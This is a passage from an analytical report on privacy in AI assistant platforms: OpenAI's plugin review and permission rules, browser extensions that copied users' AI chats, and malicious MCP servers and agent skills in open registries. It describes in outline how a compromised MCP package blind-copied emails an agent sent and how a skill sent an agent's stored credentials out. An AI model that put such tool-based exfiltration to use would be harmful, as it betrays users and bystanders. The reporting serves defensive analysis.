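*Exposed by Design* (2026), a live security test of 640 servers, argues that samples drawn from curated lists and code repositories give biased estimates of how common a problem is. That is a fair criticism of the GPT studies, which relied largely on unofficial lists and covered a small part of the more than three million GPTs that people had created by January 2024.

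*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) looked for advertising on live servers. In November 2026, the researchers contacted every server they could find, called the tools that seemed safe to call, and checked the replies and descriptions. They found advertising on 579 of 101,363 open servers, or 0.57 percent. Advertising was more common among GPTs with Actions in 2024, where AdIntelli alone reached 3.5 percent, but the two populations are too different to show a decline. The researchers also could not test almost 160,000 servers that required a login, and servers that handle personal accounts are likely to require one.

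Users would have had trouble recognising the ads that were found, since only 9.3 percent carried an explicit "sponsored" label and about 65 percent of the links concealed their destination. In about half of the cases, the server's operator had inserted the ads without an advertising network, so a rule that applied only to networks would miss many of them.

For some of these servers, the ads also depended on the words the model put in its tool call. Pouryousef and colleagues sent the same queries to 171 tools several times and got nearly identical ads. When they kept the subject but added an intention to buy, many of the ads changed. A test from outside cannot reveal whether the operators also keep the words the model sends.

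## The ChatGPT app directory: review, permissions and data rules

OpenAI's rules for its current apps address many of the faults that researchers found in plugins and GPTs, such as password fields, missing privacy policies and advertising services inside other tools. Most public information about these rules comes from OpenAI's own documentation, which sets out the requirements for developers but is weak evidence of whether they comply.

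### From launch partners to an app store

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, introduced apps in ChatGPT at the company's developer conference in October 2025. An engineer demonstrated them by searching Zillow for homes in Pittsburgh and having Canva design a poster and turn it into a slide deck, all inside the chat. Platformer's *OpenAI's platform play* compared the launch with Facebook's decision to open its platform to developers in 2007 and recalled how Facebook's effort had ended.

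Executives promised that OpenAI would share only what it needed to with developers, but gave few details. Platformer argued that OpenAI had one advantage over Facebook because it had no network of friends to expose, but that a leak could do more harm because ChatGPT stores many users' most private conversations. That advantage has since shrunk. OpenAI says the plugins for Apple's iCloud Mail and iCloud Calendar, for example, can look up a user's contacts.

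Outside developers could submit apps from 17 December 2025, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI now accepting ChatGPT app submissions from third-party devs* reported. The directory grew slowly at first. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reported that it had just over 300 apps in late March, that the apps were hard to find, and that the companies behind them had limited what they could do. By early May the directory had almost 900 apps.

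ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), up from about 800 million a year earlier. If one in a thousand connected a particular app, that app would have 1.2 million users, about four times as many as installed Kogan's quiz.

OpenAI made apps much more prominent that month. "Plugin extensions" let developers give their product a place in ChatGPT's sidebar and a panel where people can work while they chat. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) also describes automatic recommendations, in which ChatGPT suggests an app during a conversation. Subscribers can now use part of their ChatGPT plan in other companies' software too.

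OpenAI has also brought back the word "plugin" with a new meaning. A plugin is now the package that appears in the directory, and it can contain an app (still the link to an outside service), a "skill" (a set of written instructions for the model), or both.

### What a developer submits

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires developers to first verify their identity, as an individual or a business, and the directory displays the verified name. Developers also prove that they control their server's web address by placing a code there. OpenAI's software then connects to the server and copies its list of tools, including the fields each tool accepts.

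For a plugin that connects to an outside service, the developer also provides:

- a privacy policy and a contact for customer support
- a test account with sample data, if the service requires a login
- five test cases in which the plugin should act, and three in which it should not
- a video of the plugin handling the tests
- formal statements that the plugin follows OpenAI's policies.

OpenAI illustrates the negative tests with a plugin for searching notes. The plugin should not transfer $100, delete all the user's notes, or show notes from a workspace the user can't access.

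This is far more than Facebook's tick-box or the short file that described a plugin in 2023, but Kogan could probably have supplied all of it. He was a real lecturer with a registered company, and his quiz worked. Eight successful tests would have shown that the app worked as described, but they would not have revealed the sale of the data, which took place outside the app.

### What the review checks

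OpenAI has a review team, but it says only that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so outsiders can't tell how closely a person looks at each plugin. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists four common reasons for rejection:

- Reviewers can't connect to the server or log in.
- A test case gives the wrong result.
- The plugin returns types of user data that its privacy policy doesn't disclose.
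- A tool's labels don't match its behaviour.

Comparing the privacy policy with real data is clearly better than checking only the link to the policy, as Facebook did. However, OpenAI describes this check for data that a plugin sends back to ChatGPT, while the studies of GPTs were mainly about data sent from the conversation to the developer. Reviewers can see every input field because the scan copies them, but excessive fields are not among the common reasons for rejection. Either developers rarely ask for too much data or reviewers rarely object, and the documents don't show which.

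ChatGPT uses the labels in its safeguards. Developers must declare whether each tool only reads information, whether it can do something irreversible, and whether it deals with the open internet or other outside parties. They also can't hide several operations behind one general-purpose tool, because reviewers couldn't see what it does.

After approval, OpenAI scans each server daily and compares its tools with the approved versions. Suppose a notes plugin deletes its archiving tool, adds one for creating notes, and adds a "folder" field to its search tool. ChatGPT stops offering the archiving tool immediately after the next scan. The other two changes must pass automated checks before they take effect, and the model keeps using the old version of the search tool until the new field passes.

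This is a good control on gradual over-collection. If a restaurant app adds a field for the user's employer, the model will not receive the field, and so will not be prompted to fill it in, unless the change passes review.

The scan can't reveal what happens on the developer's server. OpenAI keeps a copy of each tool's definition but not of the software behind it, which developers can change without a new review as long as the tool still accepts and returns the same kinds of data. A developer could start selling booking records to a data broker without changing anything the scan examines. Facebook couldn't see what happened on developers' servers either. The same is true of any assistant that uses remote MCP servers, including Anthropic's Claude, because the protocol provides a list of tools and their replies but no view of the server's code.

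### What an app may request

Developers may collect only the minimum data that their plugin needs, under OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*. Several of the rules seem to respond directly to the problems of earlier years:

| Type of data | Rule |
|---|---|
| Passwords, API keys and one-time codes | Banned |
| Payment card data, government ID numbers and protected health information | Banned |
| Other data that local law treats as sensitive | Only if strictly necessary, with the user's consent and a prominent notice |
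| Full conversation history | Banned, though a tool may ask for a short description of what the user wants |
| Exact location | Banned; tools should rely on the rough location that ChatGPT supplies |
| Tracking and behavioural profiling | Only if disclosed, narrow and under the user's control |

Plugins also can't show advertisements, which would rule out services such as Adzedek. The "original_text" field that Carrillo and colleagues found would be hard to defend under these rules.

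An earlier ban did not stop some Actions from asking for passwords and API keys in 2024. The new review and daily scans should catch more of these requests because software can easily spot a field called "password", though a field with a vague name such as "notes" is harder to judge.

OpenAI also makes exceptions that its guidelines don't explain. It prohibits plugins from executing investment trades, but its help page on connected apps describes how adults with US accounts can confirm asset trades through certain plugins. The financial provider carries out the trade and must get separate confirmation each time. The guidelines also ban protected health information, but *Note de lansare* (2026), OpenAI's release notes, announced healthcare plugins in November.

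These cases may well have stricter terms of their own, and a healthcare plugin doesn't necessarily handle patients' records. Still, Facebook let some developers keep their access to friends' data for years without users knowing. OpenAI could avoid similar suspicion by publishing which developers have an exception, what it covers and when it ends.

### Booking a restaurant

Suppose Ana asks ChatGPT to book dinner for herself and Ben on Friday. She mentions that Ben lives on Mill Road, has just left hospital and can't eat dairy, and that she has lost her job and wants somewhere cheap.

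| Detail | What the booking app needs | What the conversation could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A part of town | The street where Ben lives |
| Guests | A table for two | Ben's name and his friendship with Ana |
| Food | Dairy-free dishes | Ben's stay in hospital |
| Price | A low price range | Ana's unemployment |
| Contact | Ana's name and a phone number or email address | Other personal details in ChatGPT's memory |

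Everything in the middle column fits into short fields, such as the number of guests or a price range. If the tool has only those fields, the model has nowhere to put the hospital or the job. But restaurants often take special requests, and an app that offers this needs a free-text field. The model might write only "no dairy, please" there, or it might also give the reason.

The guidelines reduce this risk but don't remove it. They allow a field for the user's intention if it is brief, specific to the task and meaningfully improves the result. A reviewer can reject a field for Ana's whole message, but can't predict what the model will write in a field that meets these conditions.

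The location rule fits this example poorly. OpenAI advises developers not to ask for a city or coordinates and to use the approximate location that ChatGPT provides, which can include a postcode inferred from the user's internet connection. That works if Ana wants to eat nearby, but if she lives in another town, the app would search in the wrong place and also learn roughly where she is, which it doesn't need to know.

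Ben's food intolerance may count as sensitive health data in some countries, and the developer would then need what OpenAI calls "legally adequate consent" from the user, Ana. The guidelines do not mention consent from other people whose details she provides, so Ben is in much the same position as the friends in the Canadian case, although the app receives one fact about him rather than his whole profile.

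### What the user sees, and what happens afterwards

Before enabling an app, users can read its terms and privacy policy. If it needs an account, they also see the outside service's permission screen. After that, how often ChatGPT asks for approval depends on a setting. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes these options:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before it reads information from the app or changes anything.
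- **Allow read actions:** ChatGPT reads without asking but asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** ChatGPT approves low-risk actions itself, and may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.

The low-risk option applies unless another setting overrides it. It seems sensible if the main danger is that ChatGPT will delete a file or send an embarrassing email. It protects privacy less well, because a read-only request can still disclose data.

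Searching for a table changes nothing, so the restaurant app's developer would correctly label the search as read-only. ChatGPT might then send the area, the date and the dietary request without asking Ana. She would be more likely to see a prompt when ChatGPT makes the booking, but the app would already have most of the details. In its guidelines, OpenAI mentions "outbound-data safeguards", which may stop some sensitive requests, but it doesn't explain how they work.

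If Ana chooses "Always ask", she can stop a search before ChatGPT sends it. OpenAI tells users to review each request before approving it. How much this helps depends on whether the prompt shows the exact words ChatGPT will send, which the general help page on apps doesn't specify. Even if it does, people who have to approve every search will probably stop reading the prompts.

OpenAI doesn't limit how long an app may keep the data. Developers must state in their privacy policies how long they keep it, and they must follow those policies. A developer that discloses that it keeps bookings for ten years would meet this requirement, though it might have trouble justifying the need to keep them.

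To withdraw access, Ana disconnects the app in ChatGPT's settings. She may also need to revoke the permission at the outside service, and any other accounts she has connected stay active. The guidelines do not require the developer to delete the data it already has when she disconnects, or when OpenAI removes the plugin from the directory. To have that data deleted, Ana has to rely on the app's policy and any deletion rights she has under her country's law.

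### Personal and company accounts

Employers have much more control than individual users. Workspace administrators can decide which apps are available and which employees can use them. For some apps, they can also choose which actions to allow, such as letting staff search a customer database but not edit it. When such an app gains a new action, it doesn't automatically become available in ChatGPT just because the outside service has approved it, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. Companies on the Enterprise plan can also ask OpenAI to stop employees from connecting work accounts to a personal ChatGPT account, but only for supported apps.

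OpenAI says authorised administrators on eligible Enterprise and Edu plans can also see logs, which may include the request ChatGPT sent to an app and information about the reply. An employer could therefore find out after the restaurant booking whether ChatGPT had mentioned the hospital. OpenAI's page describes no comparable log for personal accounts. Ana could ask the developer what it received, but she would have to trust the answer.

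The default rules on training also differ by account type. OpenAI does not train its models on app data from Business, Enterprise or Edu customers by default. For personal accounts, it may do so if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Whizy raised this concern in *ChatGPT is one step closer to knowing everything about you* when the directory opened. Some sources have extra protection. For example, OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* rules out training general models on data from connected Google apps, with some exceptions.

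On company accounts, administrators can add custom apps that never go through the directory's review. OpenAI warns them to treat anything sent to such an app as shared outside the company, though it does screen these connections, for instance by blocking known malicious domains. Some company apps copy files into a searchable index in advance and update it every hour. If one employee disconnects an account, the copying may continue because the company's connection can stay active for everyone else.

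### A ChatGPT identity in other apps

"Sign in with ChatGPT" lets people log in to other companies' services with their ChatGPT account. It existed by early August 2026, when *Sign in with ChatGPT* (Vaughan, 2026) described it as a standard OAuth process. In September, OpenAI extended it to let paying subscribers use part of their plan's AI allowance in 16 partner products, including the note-taking service Notion.

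With OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, an outside service receives only the user's name, email address and profile picture at sign-in. Google shares the same three items through its own sign-in button. A separate permission lets the service draw on the usage included in the user's ChatGPT subscription, up to a cap the user can set. Neither permission gives the service access to conversations or memories.

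This transfer is narrow and well defined, much closer to Facebook's later design than to its earlier one. The email address matters most because two services can use it to match their records about the same person. People can also use this sign-in when they connect some of the apps in ChatGPT's directory, and those apps then receive the user's identity as well as what the model sends.

### Facebook's controls beside OpenAI's

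The 2019 federal order required Facebook to supervise its developers in specific ways. No such order applies to ChatGPT's directory, so OpenAI sets its own rules and can change them.

| Control | What OpenAI's published rules contain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A stated purpose for each type of data | Privacy policies must give types of data and purposes, and input fields must relate to the tool's task | Partly present |
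| Review before access | OpenAI reviews plugins before they enter the public directory, but not companies' custom apps | Present for the directory |
| Repeated certification | Developers make formal statements when they submit a plugin or a new version of its package | No yearly renewal |
| Testing after approval | Daily scans of tools, and possible investigation after user reports | Present for tools; no regular audit of how developers use data |
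| Enforcement unaffected by revenue | OpenAI may remove any plugin at any time, for any reason | Unknown |

OpenAI scans daily, while the order requires Facebook to test developers' compliance only once a year. The daily scan is also better than a yearly certificate at detecting new fields, because it doesn't depend on the developer's honesty.

The lack of yearly renewal matters less in ChatGPT than it did on Facebook. An old Facebook app could keep requesting data about people who had forgotten it. A restaurant app receives conversation data only when the model calls it, so a forgotten app normally receives nothing. Renewal would still be useful for apps that people use often, because a developer's business can change while its tools stay the same.

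OpenAI can remove plugins for any reason, which is a broader power than any in the order. This is part of the problem, because OpenAI can also decline to act without explaining why. Clause d of the order restricts Facebook to considering factors such as the severity of a violation, and an outside assessor can examine the records. OpenAI's developer documents contain no scale of penalties and no figures for rejections or removals, so outsiders cannot compare how it treats large and small developers.

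### Suggestions, money and enforcement

According to the U.S. government's complaint, Facebook was more lenient with profitable developers. OpenAI may face the same temptation, depending partly on how it chooses which apps to promote.

Most approved plugins get little exposure because they appear on the directory's main pages only if OpenAI selects them. Otherwise, people need a direct link or have to search by name. A suggestion from ChatGPT during a conversation could therefore be very valuable to a developer. OpenAI states that plugins may qualify for these suggestions through "strong real-world utility and high user satisfaction", that few will receive them at launch, and that developers can't request them. It also forbids developers from writing descriptions that steer the model away from rivals. *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* (杨, 2026) reports OpenAI's assurance that users always choose which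 plugins to use and approve each one's access.

The September announcements did not include billing or revenue sharing like that in Apple's and Google's app stores (張, 2026, *蘋果、Google小心了！OpenAI新功能發動奇襲，直指App Store商業模式*). But OpenAI already has commercial ties with some developers. More than 30 partners, including Adobe and Salesforce, sell through its new Marketplace, where eligible business customers can pay for the partners' software with money they have already committed to OpenAI. In November, OpenAI launched Wallet, which lets its shopping agent pay a merchant after the user approves the items and the total.

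When Platformer asked in October 2025 whether OpenAI would auction placement, Altman answered that taking payment for something "instead of showing you what we think is best" would quickly destroy users' trust. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, expected the issue to become important and wanted to keep an open mind. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said there was "a lot of nuance" because the company sometimes doesn't know which product is best. Altman's answer was the firmest, but he did not promise never to sell placement. All three spoke before suggestions had become a major part of the product.

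They also addressed a different question from the one that Facebook's history raises. A company could refuse every payment for recommendations and still hesitate to remove a popular app that mishandles data, because its own product would become less useful. Revenue sharing would strengthen the incentive to keep the app, since the company would also lose its share of the app's sales. But the incentive can exist without revenue sharing, as Facebook's leniency toward valuable developers did not depend on taking a cut of their sales.

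Control over suggestions could also make enforcement easier. A platform may put off removing an app that millions of people use because the step is so drastic. OpenAI can instead stop recommending the app while it investigates, which limits new users without disrupting the service for existing ones. The published criteria for promotion currently cover usefulness and satisfaction, so collecting as little data as possible doesn't help an app get promoted beyond meeting the minimum required of every plugin.

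## Browser extensions and open plugin registries

OpenAI reviews only the plugins in its own directory. Browser extensions can also read ChatGPT conversations, and people can give AI agents tools from registries where anyone may publish. An assistant company has no chance to reject these extensions and tools, and an extension that copies text from the browser never triggers ChatGPT's permission prompts.

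### The VPN that copied AI chats

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a browser such as Chrome or Edge. Many extensions can read and change the pages that their users visit. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension for hiding one's IP address, was copying users' conversations with AI assistants. It had about 6 million users on Chrome and 1.3 million on Edge. Koi found the same code in three other products from the same publisher, including an ad blocker. Each of the four products had a Chrome and an Edge version, and the eight extensions together had just over 8 million users.

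The extensions targeted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI. The copying went roughly like this:

1. When a user opened one of these assistants, the extension added a script to the page, written for that particular assistant.
2. The script replaced the browser's standard functions for sending and receiving data with its own versions.
3. Every prompt and reply then passed through the script, which copied the text along with the time and a conversation number.
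4. The extension compressed the copies and sent them to the publisher's servers.

Encrypting the connection to the assistant doesn't prevent this, because the script reads the text inside the browser. The copying continued when the VPN was off, and no setting stopped it, so users had to disable or remove the extension.

Some of the 8 million probably never used an AI assistant, and some may have had two of the extensions, so the figure is an upper limit on how many people who installed them were affected. It doesn't include other people mentioned in the chats. If Ana had the VPN and asked ChatGPT how to help Ben after his stay in hospital, the publisher also received what she wrote about Ben.

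### What the publisher disclosed

The copying began on 9 July 2025 with version 5.5.0. Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically, so people who had already installed the VPN received the new code. According to Koi, they never saw the updated consent screen.

Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) quotes the screen shown to new users, which listed "pages you visit, your network connection, ChatAI communication, and security signals" among the data that the extension processed and gave the purpose as "to provide these protections". Only the privacy policy contained the sentence "We also disclose the AI prompts for marketing analytics purposes." Goodin's *Browser extensions with 8 million users collect extended AI conversations* (2025) puts the policy's length at about 6,000 words. On the Chrome store page, the developer declared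 that it did not sell user data to third parties outside approved uses.

The publisher also advertised an "AI protection" feature, which warned people before they sent personal details to a chatbot. The extension copied those details whether the feature was on or off.

Malwarebytes describes the case as a grey area, in which a company technically discloses its data collection but few people would knowingly agree to it. That description fits new users but is too generous for earlier ones, whose only notice was a privacy policy the company had revised two weeks before the update.

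The publisher, Urban Cyber Security, belongs to BiScience, a data broker (a company that trades in personal information), according to The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025). Under the privacy policy, BiScience uses the raw data to create "insights" that it shares with business partners. Koi concluded that advertisers were buying the conversations. Its evidence that the extension copied them is strong, because anyone can find this in the extension's code. Koi's account of what happened to the copies relies mainly on the privacy policy, which names no buyers.

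SC Media's *Expert flags misuse of AI chatbot messages* describes chatbot conversations on sale through a commercial marketing platform. Lee Dryburgh, an AI expert, ran 205 searches on the platform and retrieved about 490 prompts from at least 435 people. The platform had replaced users' identities with codes but kept the full conversations, which often included names, birth dates and medical details. Some came from healthcare workers who had pasted in information about their patients. The article does not link the database to Urban VPN.

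### The stores' response

Seven of the eight extensions carried a "Featured" badge from Google or Microsoft. According to Google's documentation, its staff must review an extension before it gets the badge. Koi reasoned that the reviewers had either missed the copying or seen no problem with it. Google may also have awarded the badge before the July 2025 update, when there was no copying to find. Either way, the badge remained for months after the update.

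Neither company nor the developer answered Goodin's questions about the extensions, but Microsoft told The Hacker News that it was investigating. All four Chrome versions had disappeared from the store by 18 December, and the Edge versions by 23 December. Google never confirmed that it had removed the Chrome versions, but Koi saw the Featured badge disappear the day before the extensions did, which suggests that it had.

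In July 2026 Google tightened its rules for all extensions. Under the new rules, described in *Chrome Web Store policy updates* (Walton, 2026), an extension may collect only data that is strictly necessary for its single stated purpose, and developers must tell users if they change how they handle data after installation. The announcement does not mention Urban VPN, but both rules are relevant to its case. An anonymous researcher had complained in January 2025 that BiScience and its partners added features to their extensions so that they could claim to need people's browsing history. Urban VPN could have used "AI protection" as a similar excuse for reading chats.

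Stricter wording will help only if Google checks for violations. Its earlier rules already prohibited developers from passing user data to data brokers.

### Comparison with the quiz app

| | Facebook quiz app | Urban VPN and related extensions |
|---|---|---|
| What users learned | Installers saw a permission screen with a false assurance; their friends saw nothing | New users saw the words "ChatAI communication"; earlier users got an automatic update |
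| Who approved the software | Facebook, which let developers register by accepting its rules | Google and Microsoft, which also gave most of the extensions a badge |
| Where the data went | To Kogan's company, then to SCL and Cambridge Analytica | To the publisher, then to BiScience and its partners under the privacy policy |
| Whether anyone could recall it | Facebook's deletion certificates failed, and the FTC ordered deletion years later | Removal from the stores did not affect conversations already collected |

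The quiz app got its data through Facebook's API, so Facebook could have protected people by changing the API, as it eventually did. OpenAI and Anthropic can't do the same, because they have to send readable text to the user's browser, where an extension with access to the page can copy it. They may not be able to detect the copying, since the copies go straight from the user's computer to the extension's publisher. The browser's maker and the extension store are in a much better position to act. Google had a further reason to do so, because the extensions were also copying conversations with its own assistant, Gemini.

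The consent wording might also make a legal case against Urban VPN harder than the one against Cambridge Analytica. That case was based on a false promise, whereas Urban VPN did mention AI conversations. A regulator would probably have to argue that the stated purpose was misleading, or rely on the developer's declaration in the store.

### Updates that undo a refusal

Microsoft investigated another group of extensions, which posed as AI assistants and had about 900,000 installations. The extensions recorded the addresses of nearly all the pages people visited, along with excerpts from chats with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and similar services. Users could decline the collection at first, but later updates switched it back on. In some cases, a browser with a built-in AI agent downloaded the extension without the user's explicit approval.

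Google removed one of these extensions in January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Extension Banned for Stealing AI Chats Returns to Chrome Store* (2026) reports that it was back in the store by August, under a listing that falsely named DeepSeek AI as the developer. The operators released a clean version in late July. About two weeks later, they released an update that added 21 lines of code to open links that earned them a commission. The new code did not take chats, but the operators could have used an update to add code that did.

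### Two open registries

A registry is a public catalogue from which people download software. Some registries let anyone publish with few or no checks, and AI tools now appear in many of them.

One example is postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let an assistant send email through a service called Postmark. Its publisher put it on npm, a large registry for JavaScript code. Fifteen versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to an address the publisher controlled. Koi, which discovered this in September 2025, called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The copied emails could include invoices, internal memos and password resets. The intended recipients were bystanders who had no way to know that an AI tool was involved.

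The assistant could not have detected the theft. It called the tool to send an email, and the tool returned confirmation that the email had been sent.

Koi emphasises how much trust the package had earned over those fifteen versions, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so the clean period lasted about two days. The extent of the harm is uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that 300 organisations were affected, based on a guess that a fifth of the downloads were in use. ThaiCERT puts total downloads at about 1,643, which is compatible with Koi's weekly figure if the package was online for little more than a week. Nobody has counted the affected organisations or emails.

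When Koi contacted the publisher, he deleted the package from npm without replying. That prevented new downloads, but copies that people had already installed kept sending emails to him.

The other example is ClawHub, a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent that many people connect to their email, calendars and messaging apps. Koi checked all 2,857 skills there in early 2026 and judged 341 to be malicious, 335 of them from what looked like a single campaign. Most of the malicious skills came with instructions to install extra software first, which stole passwords, browser data and files. One skill, presented as a source of weather reports, sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

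That is about 12 percent of skills in the first check and 8 percent in the second. Other counts differ widely. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 skills, identified 49 (2 percent) as likely malicious, while the security company Bitdefender reported about 17 percent. The marketplace was changing quickly when the samples were taken, and the security firms sell protection against such software. Even 2 percent is high for a catalogue whose entries can use the user's own access to mail and files.

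### What a registry can check

Confirming the publisher's identity would not have been enough with postmark-mcp, because he apparently used his real name and had a history of legitimate projects. The package's name was misleading. Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package and had not put its own MCP server on npm, so anyone could take the name. A registry could require publishers who use a company's name to prove that they control its domain. This would have blocked the impersonation, but the same man could still have published the same code under another name.

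It can also scan code. ClawHub began doing this in February 2026, when OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. ClawHub automatically approves skills found harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans every active skill daily. The maintainers called the scanning "not a silver bullet", according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026).

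They were right to be cautious. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that the scans had not blocked. Two used much the same trick as the skills in Koi's audit. Another had 22 megabytes of filler in one file, which made it too large for many scanners to process. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. It is hard to tell from these five how often the scans fail, since Unit 42 does not report how many harmful skills the scans caught.

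A third possible control is to sign each release. The publisher creates a signature with a secret key, and anyone can then check that the file came from the holder of that key and has not changed since. Signatures protect people from outsiders who tamper with a file, but they would not have stopped version 1.0.16, because its author could have signed it himself. Letting users choose a fixed version can still help, because someone who has examined version 1.0.15 can stay on it, although they will miss later security fixes.

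None of these checks works well on software that gets its instructions from somewhere else. One skill that Unit 42 found gave advice on banks and brokers. Each time someone used it, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommended them with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations without changing the skill's files, so a daily scan of those files would not have detected the change. Remote MCP servers are even harder to check because registries, like OpenAI's reviewers, don't have access to their code.

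### The case for open registration

Supporters of open registries argue that a gatekeeper can exclude its rivals and charge everyone else for entry. Facebook's treatment of Vine shows that the concern about excluding rivals is realistic, and OpenAI reserves the right to remove any plugin for any reason. Google's new extension rules give it a similar opportunity because they prohibit extensions designed to get around the "usage restrictions" of AI services. That could cover a tool for attacking an assistant, and perhaps also one that copies a user's own chats into a competitor's product against the first company's terms. Google has an interest in how broadly it reads the rule because it makes an assistant itself.

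The browser cases also weaken the main argument for gatekeepers, that their approval keeps people safe. Urban VPN reached millions of people through reviewed stores, with a badge that encouraged them to trust it. The malicious Postmark package, which was in an open registry, had fewer than 2,000 downloads. This difference doesn't show that open registries are safer, because Chrome's store has a far larger audience and none of these sources gives the share of its extensions that are malicious. ClawHub's first weeks are strong evidence against having no checks at all.

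But a registry can check software without deciding which businesses may compete. It can require publishers to prove they control a web address, scan their software for malware, and notify users when an update starts collecting new data. These measures apply equally to rivals and partners. Publishing the reasons for each rejection would also make favouritism easier to detect. The argument about gatekeepers is therefore a good reason to limit a registry's discretion, but not to let people publish under another company's name.

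Entry fees would probably do little for security. According to Koi, the malware behind the main ClawHub campaign rents for $500 to $1,000 a month. A small charge would not deter criminals who can afford that, but it might deter a student with a useful free tool.

Another advantage of open registries is that outsiders can inspect their contents. Koi could examine every skill on ClawHub because anyone could download them all, and it could read Urban VPN's code because extensions run on the user's computer. This advantage comes from access to the code, not from open registration, so a reviewed store can offer it too. Neither can offer it for code that runs on a remote server.

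## Messages, mail and bank accounts: the assistant as the third-party app

People also deliberately connect their private messages to an assistant, without any malicious extension. The AI company is then the third party seeking data held by Apple, Google or a bank, much as Kogan's app sought data from Facebook. These three kinds of data holder differ greatly in how much they can control what data the AI company gets and what it does with the data afterwards.

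### Apple Messages

On 20 August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search, summarise and reply to conversations in Apple's Messages app. It covers iMessage, Apple's encrypted messaging service, as well as SMS texts and RCS, the newer standard replacing them. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026), the plugin needs a Mac with Apple's own chips and works only in Work and Codex, ChatGPT's modes for longer tasks and for programming. OpenAI suggests asking it to find birthdays in the user's messages and add them to a calendar. Ana's reminder app did much the same job, but the plugin would get the birthdays from what her friends wrote to her.

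The plugin reads messages from a database that the Messages app keeps on the Mac's disk, without using a platform's API or an access token. Ana would have to turn on Full Disk Access, which lets a program open files that the Mac normally blocks other programs from opening, and Accessibility, which lets a program operate the buttons and menus of other apps. ChatGPT also needs access to her contacts' names and permission to control Messages through AppleScript, Apple's language for automating Mac software.

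Full Disk Access is much broader than the task requires. Proton, a privacy company, points out that the permission also covers Apple's Mail app, Safari's browsing history and local backups. No technical barrier limits ChatGPT to the messages, and a later version could read more without asking again. Proton sells a competing assistant, so it has a commercial reason to stress this, and it gives no example of ChatGPT reading other data. But the Mac has no permission for the message archive alone, whereas even the first version of Facebook's Graph API divided friends' data into categories.

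The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* notes that none of this requires Apple's cooperation. The plugin works without Apple reviewing it or agreeing terms with OpenAI about what happens to the text, so Apple lacks the controls that Facebook had and neglected. Other companies can do the same. Since March 2026, Claude has had an extension that reads messages and searches contacts, according to Anthropic's *Read and Send iMessages* (2026).

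### What leaves the Mac

OpenAI's assurances mostly concern when ChatGPT reads messages and where it stores them. Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, reports that the plugin runs locally by default, that ChatGPT does not index the archive, and that it reads messages only when a user's request calls for them. OpenAI also told TechCrunch that message content stays on the user's computer, not on its servers, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*, though users can choose to save conversations to the cloud.

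Text stored locally may still be processed elsewhere. Suppose Ana asks ChatGPT when Ben wants to go on holiday. Software on her Mac can search the archive, but the language model that interprets the results runs on OpenAI's computers, so the messages it reads must be sent there. If the search finds forty messages from Ben, some will probably be about other things. The Next Web criticised OpenAI for not specifying in its release notes which parts of a conversation it sends for processing.

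OpenAI has also changed its general description of storage. In July 2026, before the plugin came out, it wrote that desktop Work threads "remain on that computer". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the passage as an unsuccessful attempt at clarity. A later help page, *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, warns that OpenAI may store messages and task context in the cloud even when the work runs locally. "Messages" here presumably means the user's exchanges with ChatGPT, but task context could easily include texts from Ben. OpenAI may treat the Apple plugin more strictly than Work in general, but the help page doesn't make an exception for it.

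Once ChatGPT has read a text, OpenAI can handle it like any other conversation, according to Proton, and can train on it if the user has a personal account and hasn't switched training off. According to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, users can delete regular chats in the Mac app, and OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it keeps them for security or legal reasons or has already separated them from the account. Only Ana can switch off training or delete the chat. Ben has no chat to delete, and his own ChatGPT settings, if he has an account, don't cover his messages in the thread.

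By default, ChatGPT asks for approval before sending each message (iClarified, *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin*, 2026). Users can grant lasting approval instead, though OpenAI advises them to do so only with care. OpenAI also acknowledges a fault that lets certain tasks disable the prompt. Even when the prompt works, it only protects Ben from receiving a message that Ana did not intend to send, and does not stop ChatGPT from reading the messages he has already sent her.

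### The friends in the thread

When OpenAI introduced apps in October 2025, Casey Newton wrote in Platformer that the company, unlike Facebook, "has no friend graph to worry about", meaning a map of who knows whom. He was considering what developers might get from ChatGPT, and his remark was fair for the product he had just seen.

Ten months later, ChatGPT could draw such a map for anyone who connected their messages. The Next Web reports that the plugin can summarise whom a person talks to and what they discuss. This reveals more than a list of Facebook friends, because it shows which friendships are active and what people say in private.

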